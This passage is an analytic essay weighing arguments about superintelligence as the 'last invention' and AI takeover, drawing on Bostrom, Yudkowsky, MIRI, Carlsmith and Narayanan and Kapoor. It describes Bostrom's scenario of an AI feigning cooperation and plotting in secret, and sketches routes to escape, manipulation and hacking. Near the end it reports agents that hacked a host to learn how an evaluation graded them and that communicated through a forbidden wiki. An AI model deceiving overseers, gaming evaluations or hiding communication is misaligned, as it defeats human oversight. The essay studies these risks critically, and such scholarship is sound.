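Bostrom's other reason is that a superintelligence's first goal might direct the future indefinitely if the machine had no rivals, a position he later called a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence with one clearly defined top goal would have a reason to keep it, because it would judge any change by that goal, and adopting a different one would make the original less likely to be achieved. The goal could be the welfare of everyone, the wishes of a small group or the manufacture of paperclips.

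This is a good argument about agents with a definite top goal, but Bostrom concedes that humans may not have one. It is unclear how far the argument applies to today's AI systems, which pick up their dispositions in training instead of following a goal a programmer wrote down.

Bostrom drew the practical conclusion that superintelligence deserves priority over other powerful technologies, especially nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology for them. With made-up risks of 20 percent for nanotechnology and 30 percent for superintelligence, the chances of getting through are:

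Nanotechnology first: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Superintelligence first: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70

The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers cut its risk from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent, it would be better to wait. At 12.5 percent the two options are equal, because 0.8 × 0.875 is also 0.70. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but taking great care can require delay. The claim that superintelligence would decide everything else is a strong reason to prepare for it before other technologies, but it is a reason to build it early only if waiting would not make it much safer.

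### Four meanings of "final"

People who call superintelligence the final invention or revolution may mean any of four things, and Good's premises support only one of them.

| Superintelligence is the last… | Do Good's premises support it? | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| invention people need to make | Yes, if the machine is docile | Copies are affordable and can get things built and tested |
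| invention people do make | No | People give up inventing or die out |
| technological revolution in history | No | Nothing revolutionary remains to be invented |
| choice people control | No | People can't overrule the machine or change its goals |

Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but this doesn't follow from their being better at design than people. People might keep inventing because they don't trust the machines, or for pleasure, as they still play chess after Deep Blue.

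Good's argument suggests that superintelligence would not be the last revolution in history. Machines that keep designing better machines would presumably cause one revolution after another, though people wouldn't have to start them.

Good's premises can't show that superintelligence is the last choice people control, because they leave open what goals the machine will have. If it is docile, people no longer need to invent but still decide what to ask for. If it isn't, they may lose control while still badly needing inventions that it won't provide. So the hopeful and frightening meanings of "final" usually belong to different outcomes, though the same slogan covers both. Both could come true if people deliberately and permanently handed control to a machine that served them well.

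### Running out of things to invent

The best reason to expect technological revolutions to end is technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all feasible capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines Bostrom's conjecture as the claim that people or their successors will eventually obtain every capability that physics allows, provided they don't stop scientific and technological development.

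The laws of physics limit which machines can be built. If a civilisation keeps exploring what is possible within those limits and doesn't forget what it has learned, it should eventually run out of major discoveries. There might still be endless new gadgets, just as there are endless new chess games, but none would greatly extend what the civilisation could do. Superintelligence might shorten the search from many thousands of years to a few decades. It would then be the last revolution that humans had to start, and any later revolutions would end when the major discoveries ran out.

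The word "eventually" leaves the date open, and the proviso is a large one. A civilisation might destroy itself or permanently forbid some lines of research. A superintelligence might also stop at modest technology if its goal needed nothing more. A civilisation that did reach technological maturity would have no more technological revolutions, but it could still go through political upheavals or change its values.

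### Could there be another growth mode afterwards?

The economist Robin Hanson's work offers a reason to doubt that the next revolution will be the last. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models the size of the world economy over two million years as three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | When it became dominant |
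|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson combined an older mode of size x with a newer one of size y by the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two add up. The switch is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is near 0. The best fit was 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. These values make sense if farmers competed with hunters for the same land while farms and factories helped each other. The low value for industry also explains how an industrial revolution that began in the eighteenth century could become dominant only in 2020.

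Hanson then asked how short the doubling time would be in a fourth mode if growth sped up by as much as it had in earlier transitions. The doubling time had halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each transition. Halving 6.3 years as many times leaves about two weeks. If revolutions come in a series like this, there seems to be no special reason for the next to be the last.

The model is a weak basis for forecasts because it relies on very few transitions and on rough guesses about prehistory. A simpler version that fits almost as well gives doubling times for the next growth mode ranging from under three weeks to four years. In recent decades the world economy has taken twenty years or more to double, so the 6.3-year doubling time has yet to appear. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record may instead show continuous acceleration, in which case there are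 no separate modes.

Hanson's own figures also limit the objection. Even a mode that doubled the economy only every two years, for twenty doublings, would end after forty years. Hanson didn't know how many faster modes might follow it, but thought the economy would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades at most. So there could be several more revolutions, but they would soon end. Good's conclusion still holds, since machines could start the later modes without human inventors.

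### A century of progress in ten years

A more practical objection is that people might still have a great deal to do even if there were nothing more to invent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise the view that everything depends on getting AI to share human goals, after which it will solve all our other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that the total research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, its growth will largely determine how fast the total grows. Discoveries get harder as easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate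 that research effort would have to nearly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level after ten years, to fit a century of progress into a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI does not speed up its own software development, and effort still grows fivefold a year. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold progress back, but the two still think such a decade is more likely than not.

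To show what it would feel like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would have to make similarly fast decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems, such as finding new drugs, can be left to a superintelligence that shares our goals. But other problems arrive before superintelligence does. Someone might use an AI that is very capable but not superintelligent to seize a government, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Some opportunities also disappear once superintelligence is built. Two countries racing to build it might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all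 of them, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that incentive, and a superintelligence can't restore the uncertainty that created it.

This point is consistent with Good's claim, which was only that people wouldn't need to invent. Good himself predicted in 1962 that the machines would have to help with problems they had caused, including overpopulation from the elimination of disease. But the point does count against treating superintelligence as a reason to put off everything else. On this view, superintelligence deserves priority, but much of the work it calls for is ordinary politics that has to happen first.

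### If another technology is decisive first

Superintelligence can't be the last invention if people never build it. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, considered human-level machine intelligence very likely if progress continues, with superintelligence shortly afterwards, but allowed that some other dangerous technology might destroy us first. Engineered pathogens are an obvious candidate. This possibility doesn't refute Good's argument, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists. But anyone arguing that superintelligence should take priority then has to compare its urgency with that of threats that could arrive sooner.

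A technology could also be decisive without killing anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about automated armies and police forces that never disobey, which could free a dictator from needing human supporters. A regime that secure might decide that superintelligence was too risky to build. Vinge argued that a ban would not work because better automation gives such a large competitive advantage that someone else would always get it first. His argument is strong in a world of rival states, but it fails if one regime has already eliminated its rivals.

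## The argument from human dominance over other species

Good reasoned about what a machine could invent, whereas Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell start from the fact that one species of ape, humans, came to control the fate of most other large animals, apparently because it was cleverer. If a modest advantage in intelligence gave humans that control, a machine with a much bigger advantage might gain the same control over us. Human dominance is the closest thing to a real test of the competition claim, though it has happened only once.

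### A species without claws

Yudkowsky wrote *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. The essay begins five million years ago, when predators relied on teeth and claws and their prey relied on shells, horns, venom and camouflage. Whenever one species grew a shell, another evolved a way to crack it, and nobody watching would have expected an ultimate weapon to appear.

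Our ancestors had no shells, claws or venom. Their fingers were too weak to cut stone and far too big to handle DNA, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal. An observer judging by their bodies alone would have ruled out steel, let alone nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Humans achieved all of these by making tools that let them make better tools. Yudkowsky therefore finds it odd when people assume that an AI with internet access can't do much until someone builds it a robot body.

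He gives a similar answer to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that success also takes charisma and money. He argues that people used their intelligence to invent guns, that charisma comes from the brain, and that people also invented money, which works only because they go on believing in it.

Human intelligence explains why guns and money exist, but not who has them. An ordinary person with a gun will usually beat an unarmed genius, even though it took clever people to invent the gun. Charisma can depend on the brain without being part of intelligence.

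Yudkowsky also noticed that people find it hard to believe that a single thing could take us to Mars, prove the Riemann hypothesis and cure cancer and ageing. He replied that one "trick" had already cured smallpox, built aeroplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire. But people did those things thousands of years apart, so a machine needn't gain such powers all at once either, even if they all come from the same source.

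### From mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The rest of the line is for minds that don't exist yet. Any two people are close together on this scale because they have nearly the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky calls the everyday scale, which seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial.

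The relevant evidence depends on the scale used to compare intelligence. If a superintelligence would be to us as Einstein was to an average person, we should look at how much power geniuses have, which is often not much. If it would be to us as we are to mice, we should look at what humans have done to other species.

The line in Yudkowsky's drawing has no units. Measured by anatomy, Einstein and the village idiot are close together, but so are humans and chimpanzees. Measured by achievement, humans are far from chimpanzees, but Einstein is also far from someone who can't do algebra. The drawing is right only if small differences in the brain produce enormous differences in ability between species but only modest ones between people. It doesn't establish this, though it may well be true.

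Russell doesn't think a single scale of intelligence works for machines. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) responds to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, even for strings of digits, and still survive only because we allow it. One species can dominate another without being better at everything. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it means that "more intelligent" has to mean better at the abilities that matter, and we know which abilities those are mainly by looking at which species became dominant.

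If all humans occupy a short stretch of the line, machines should pass through it quickly. In Go they did. Within about a year, programs went from never having won a match against a professional to winning every match against the best players. Chess programs took decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion. Language models fell somewhere in between, going from making mistakes in school arithmetic in 2020 to proving famous conjectures in 2026.

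### The gorilla problem

Russell calls the argument the gorilla problem. In *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) writes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance about ten million years ago. Gorillas' survival now depends more on what people decide than on what gorillas do.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of keeping power forever over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, which is narrower than the ability to change the world. To keep that power, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

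Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He begins with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and an enormous copper mine in Utah, which no other species could have built. He credits them to a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, which people use within an inherited culture and technology. He calls this cluster "intelligence" for convenience but says his argument depends very little on the word. He says he doesn't mean a broader ability to solve problems or achieve objectives, so his version isn't true by definition.

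Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or equipment would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train machines.

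He still thinks the comparison justifies extreme caution. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. MIRI's leaders accept much the same comparison and put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively. The two estimates cover slightly different events, but the gap between them comes mostly from disagreement over whether people can control the goals of what they build, not from the comparison with gorillas.

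### Bostrom's six superpowers

Human dominance over gorillas doesn't show how a program on a server would come to control anyone. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tries to supply the missing steps. He attributes human dominance to a slight improvement in the brain that let people pass on culture more efficiently, so that knowledge built up over generations. By one estimate, humans now take 24 percent of what the planet's ecosystems produce. A machine that accumulated knowledge much faster and planned better could be extremely powerful.

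Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding superpower. He doesn't try to measure how intelligent an AI would be because, he writes, if we knew it had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do.

| Superpower | What a machine could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve itself and develop abilities it lacks |
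| Strategising | Reach distant goals despite intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Take over computers, money, infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Design weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

A machine with one of these skills could often get the others. One that excelled at AI programming could write itself new skills, including social ones. A good strategist could put itself where human researchers would want to improve it, and a machine that was only good at making money could pay researchers to improve it. Bostrom is less sure about a system that is brilliant at engineering and nothing else, because real projects also involve working out what users want, obtaining materials and dealing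 with unexpected faults.

Most of these exchanges need other people to cooperate, or at least not to notice. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant worried about a trading AI that accumulated trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would shut the stock markets before it let one trader accumulate that much, and would make people sign for their shares in person. Yudkowsky's remark that money depends on belief suggests a limit on the machine's power here, because people can stop honouring its money.

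Secrecy is therefore important in Bostrom's takeover scenario. Programmers build a system that can help improve itself. Once it is better at AI design than they are, its abilities increase rapidly. It then plans in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

A superintelligence would need hands at some point, but it could use someone else's. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," Bostrom writes, and one willing accomplice would probably be enough. He illustrates this with a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by email and gets somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom observes that most of the plan takes only human-level skill, except for designing the proteins and getting from the crude machine to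 advanced nanotechnology. AI can now predict the shapes of proteins very well, but no such machine exists, so the remaining steps are evidently much harder than predicting how a protein folds.

### From a lead to world domination

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A machine that meets his definition of a superpower would already have most of that lead. To have the technology research superpower, for instance, a system must be substantially better at research than the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent can have that superpower at a time. A system that far ahead in research, strategy and hacking could presumably get its way.

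But a machine better than any human engineer would not meet this standard unless it also outdid all engineers working together with the help of all other AI systems. Bostrom thinks one project could get that far ahead if progress became fast enough. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be 64 times as capable if ability doubled every month, but only about 1.2 times as capable if it doubled every two years. He therefore expects a single winner if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast or moderately fast, and is less confident of one if it is slow.

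A country or a machine might also have such an advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom doubts that it could have done so without enormous moral, economic and human damage. He adds that people who seize power have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the sixty therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

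Bostrom argues that a single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, and that a big enough technological lead would make it easy to disarm everyone else. This is persuasive for one agent with one set of goals, but less obviously so for a million copies of a program running in different places, which is how people use AI. Two copies of the same chess program will both try to win when they play each other. Copies would act as one agent only if they were pursuing the same outcome and could coordinate on how to achieve it.

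### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose first chapter is called "Humanity's Special Power". They treat intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer events towards a chosen outcome. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn another form of energy into motion.

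The comparison answers the objection that machines don't think as people do, because they wouldn't need to. But it has the same problem as Yudkowsky's optimisation power, because how well an agent can steer events depends on the means available to it as well as its intelligence.

*The Problem* (2025), MIRI's current position paper, which colleagues wrote and the two men reviewed, compares superintelligence to a new species that is indifferent to human life. At a minimum, the paper says, superintelligence would be like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as we do, so that each does about 190 years of thinking a week. MIRI expects them to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

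MIRI accepts that technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times as fast, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't let anyone shop a hundred times faster. But it expects fast thinkers to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run many simulations because every real test is expensive. Fast thinkers might also prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, because experiments on them take less time.

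The paper defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, which is more than superior thinking. An AI that is already better at war would obviously be likely to win one, so MIRI has to show that a system that only thinks better would soon acquire the other capacities. Its main argument for this is the imaginary nation of scientists.

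In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, the main dispute was about how suddenly vastly superhuman AI would arrive. One critic argued that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years first, vastly superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world, where people can use the earlier systems to study and guard the later ones. The critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

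A defender of the paper compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, at some point it will be able to burn the city down, and methods that worked on the harmless baby will then have to work on the adult the first time. The critic replied that a change of circumstances isn't enough to make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who predicts failure, the critic said, has to explain what about the change would make the methods fail.

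Humans emerged very gradually, which didn't help gorillas, but gorillas had no idea what was happening. People do know, and they can use the time if they choose to, so the gorilla comparison doesn't settle whether a gradual transition would help them. Another commenter who defended the paper's main point conceded that the paper had exaggerated how quickly AI overtakes people. By December 2025, the passage on board games and proteins on MIRI's own page no longer described AI as "vastly" surpassing humans.

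### What can one case show?

Human dominance is a single case in which several possible causes appeared together, so it can't show how much intelligence contributed on its own. Humans had versatile hands, speech and large groups as well as clever brains. They are also unusually good at throwing things and, because they sweat, at running long distances. Elephants and dolphins have large brains but no hands, and other apes have hands, but none of these animals has built cities. Humans probably needed several of these traits at once to become dominant.

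Advocates reply that a machine wouldn't need to evolve such traits because it could get the same abilities in other ways. It already has language, can work in groups with its own copies, and can hire people or operate robots. Carlsmith makes the related point that non-human agents could also form groups and create technology. This largely answers the worry about a missing body, although the people a machine hires can refuse to help. It doesn't support the claim that intelligence alone made humans powerful, and experiments comparing young children with apes suggest that learning from others was a large part of the reason.

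Among other animals, power doesn't rise steadily with intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom that brains grew far more during the earlier evolution leading to humans than in the last step, but without a comparable gain in power. One explanation is that our ancestors crossed a threshold beyond which each generation could build on what the last had learned. If that explains the gain, a further increase in intelligence might not bring another such leap, because humans have already crossed the threshold.

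Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests that people with stone axes and fire may already have had enough ability to reach the stars eventually, provided they were patient, united and careful to avoid extinction. On that view, more intelligence would mainly let its owner achieve the same things sooner, though achieving them before rivals do can be decisive.

Human dominance also took a very long time. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was uncommon and had a few good tools. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory humanity needed about a million years to grow its productive capacity enough to support another million people. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Human brains have changed little since 5000 BC, so most of the acceleration since then must have come from something else, such as larger populations and accumulated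 knowledge.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI answers that speed would compress history. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do 250,000 years of thinking, nearly the whole lifetime of our species, in three months. It would also start with humanity's written knowledge, so it wouldn't have to discover farming. But our ancestors also had to clear land, raise children and wait for harvests, and faster thinking doesn't speed up any of these. MIRI allows that a discovery requiring a giant particle accelerator might have to wait until one is built.

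Davis also asked why a superintelligence should have the power over us that we have over a mouse. It might be more like an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than a mouse but no special power over it. MIRI replies that no two animals differ in speed by anything like a factor of a million, and that evolution could not easily have produced such a difference. *The Problem* adds that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, while engineers can often expand an AI just by connecting more chips.

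These are good reasons to think that the gap could be enormous. But the more it differs from any gap between animals, the less we can learn about it from the history of animals. If machines would be unlike anything evolution has produced, the fate of the gorillas is a reason for caution but weak evidence about who would win. The argument then depends on whether a fast mind could turn its thinking into money, weapons and allies before people stopped it.

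## The reply that intelligence is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a very capable machine could gain money, weapons and allies only if people let it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. Narayanan was still defending this view in October 2026, in a *New York Times* interview with Ezra Klein titled "Intelligence Isn't Power".

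They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform most work over some decades, and they accept that its abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They deny that growing ability will by itself put machines in charge.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is "the ability to modify one's environment". A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but had no influence beyond the board. In 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The program was not intelligent, but it had power because its owners had connected it to the stock market.

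Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the difference to knowledge, tools and technology. They write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

This is good evidence that a human brain isn't enough to make anyone powerful, but much weaker evidence about what a better brain would do. Human brains have stayed roughly the same while technology changed, so we can't learn from history how much power a big change in the brain would bring. Chimpanzees do have different brains from ours, but they also have different hands and no speech, so comparing them with humans doesn't isolate the effect of the brain.

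Narayanan and Kapoor compare superintelligence with people who use AI, rather than with the usual unaided human. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than those people. They make an exception for chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think speed matters this much in few real tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

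Recent AI proofs have made mathematics more like chess since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this. They could reply that mathematics is another special case, because a computer can check a proof at no risk to anyone, which isn't possible with a foreign policy. A more serious problem with their comparison is that a person with an AI assistant is a match for a hostile AI only if the assistant is really on that person's side. If it isn't, the person faces two opponents without help.

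### Limits outside the machine

People lose control only if a capable system gains a lot of power and then uses it against them. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, giving the system goals that people would approve of. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining the power. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," Narayanan said on the podcast *Hard Fork* (quoted in Harvard's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). It also depends on the system's environment, which people control.

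Much of what they propose comes from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an AI that books flights might have access to a calendar and a travel budget but not the company's bank account. Circuit breakers shut a system down when it crosses a safety limit. Designers can make a system's actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. The pair don't want a person to approve every decision, because either that person would end up approving everything or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

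Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to reward this sort of care, and offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason, which seems likely. But car crashes are easy to notice, and they concede that social media turned out differently because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a particular product. An AI that makes bad decisions about loans or job applicants is more like social media in this respect.

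They also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and the dynamics are different. That is reasonable for an essay mainly about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about power. Armies have some of the strongest reasons to let a faster system make decisions, and they can't rely on market pressure to restrain a careless enemy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis more simply. It argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Better technology can exist long before institutions are ready to use it. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are well known. Electricity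 made little difference to factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

They predicted that the effects of AI would come slowly even if its abilities grew fast, so the advances of 2026 don't refute them. But it is hard to say what would. They say their thesis is "almost tautological" to the many readers who already share it. They do accept that they may be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

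### Smarter at what?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the ranking of intelligence on a line from the mouse to Einstein and beyond, because nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale. Kevin Kelly made this objection more fully in 2017, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, the argument that Russell answered. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Kelly also denied that humans have general-purpose minds and thought that intelligence was only one factor in progress.

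Some arithmetic shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose that minds differ in ten abilities, all independent of one another, and that we pick two minds at random. The chance that the first is better at all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The second has the same chance, so one of them beats the other at everything in only about 0.2 percent of pairings. In the rest, each is better than the other at something, so the ranking depends on the weights, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Among people, the figure would be higher because of the g-factor.

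But developers deliberately look for tasks on which their systems do worse than people, and then train them to do better. There may be no fact about which of two Olympic decathletes is more athletic, but either would beat a ten-year-old in all ten events. Kelly's argument doesn't rule out a machine as far ahead of us as the decathletes are of the child.

As Russell's example of chimpanzees' memories suggests, the machine wouldn't have to be better than people at everything. A struggle for control of a company or a country would probably involve planning, persuasion, programming and an understanding of institutions. A system that was much better than people at all of these would have a large advantage, even if people remained better at unrelated tasks. If the decisive abilities included some that machines lacked, such as inspiring personal loyalty, people might still win. Kelly's argument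 is therefore a good reason to ask which abilities a contest requires, but it gives no reason to think that people have them.

Other writers have made similar objections more recently. In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane says that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that we should be having. Brock argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts, and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test."

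However, the competition claim, that a more intelligent process beats a less intelligent one, would need only a ranking of intelligence. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and can put diamond above quartz without saying how much harder it is. Brock's objection is more serious for Kurzweil's prediction that human intelligence will multiply billions of times, because it is unclear what quantity would multiply.

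### If machines can use the tools

Until now, only people could use most technology, so it hardly mattered whether power came from the tools or from the minds using them. The distinction becomes very important if machines can use the tools too. AI systems already write and run software. If they can also invent and operate other tools, technology will add to their power as it has added to ours.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything people can. The blogger sees no reason to think any task is out of reach, including managing other AIs, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. This should work well for jobs that millions of people do every day. It is less promising for rare ones, such as negotiating the end of a war, though an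 AI might learn those by other means.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many organisations depend on unwritten knowledge, which machines would have to learn on the job, one industry or even one company at a time. Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let them learn by crashing. This is a strong argument that machines will learn some jobs slowly, but it doesn't show that they will never learn them.

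Another critic, the writer Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years. Alexander thinks much depends on whether AI can improve its own design, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this. In their guide, they reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. That is a good point if most of those bottlenecks are physical or legal. But some may exist only because nobody has found a way around them yet, and an AI that was better at design might find one.

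Alexander also disputes the pair's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both, because chance determines much of the outcome. Alexander replies that it would be strange if we had reached the limit, since humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability.

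Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they weren't talking about unaided brains. Their forecasters have polls, training and software, and can use whatever AI research teaches them about forecasting, so they get better as AI does.

That is a fair correction, but it makes the prediction easier to defend and less useful. It implies that a machine can't stay far ahead of people who can borrow its methods. People facing a hostile machine, or a rival company that keeps its best system to itself, couldn't count on borrowing those methods.

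### Giving power away

Olivia Helen (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more than the title suggests. On whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, Helen thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong. But Helen objects that they infer too much from slow effects. Like the lily pads in Kurzweil's story, which seemed harmless early on, AI may change things gradually at first without being continuous with earlier technologies.

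Critics also point out that people may hand power to AI because it is profitable or convenient. A retailer might let an AI set its prices because that raises profits, then choose its suppliers, and later decide whom to hire. Each decision could be sensible, and for a while the managers could reverse it. After ten years, the company might have nobody left who knew how to do the work.

A participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI that can run an entire company without human input. According to another comment there, he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. What counts as such an assistant is debatable, but agents that finish a day's worth of software work come much closer than anything available when he and Kapoor published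 their essay.

This is probably the most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it accepts their distinction between capability and power. If people decide how much power AI gets, they can decide badly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the risks to discourage companies from giving up too much control. That should work when a company suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, but it will work less well when other people suffer them or when competitors who delegate more are winning.

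An AI might also gain access that nobody intended to give it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other, which they were not supposed to do. AI safety researchers have largely treated these incidents as failures of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view as a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

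The incidents support both sides to some extent. They show that a system's power depends both on the access people give it and on how well they secure everything else. But a system needs a weakness to break in, and people can usually fix a weakness once they know about it. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are real, but people have to build them before a system tests them, and even one of the leading AI companies failed to do so.

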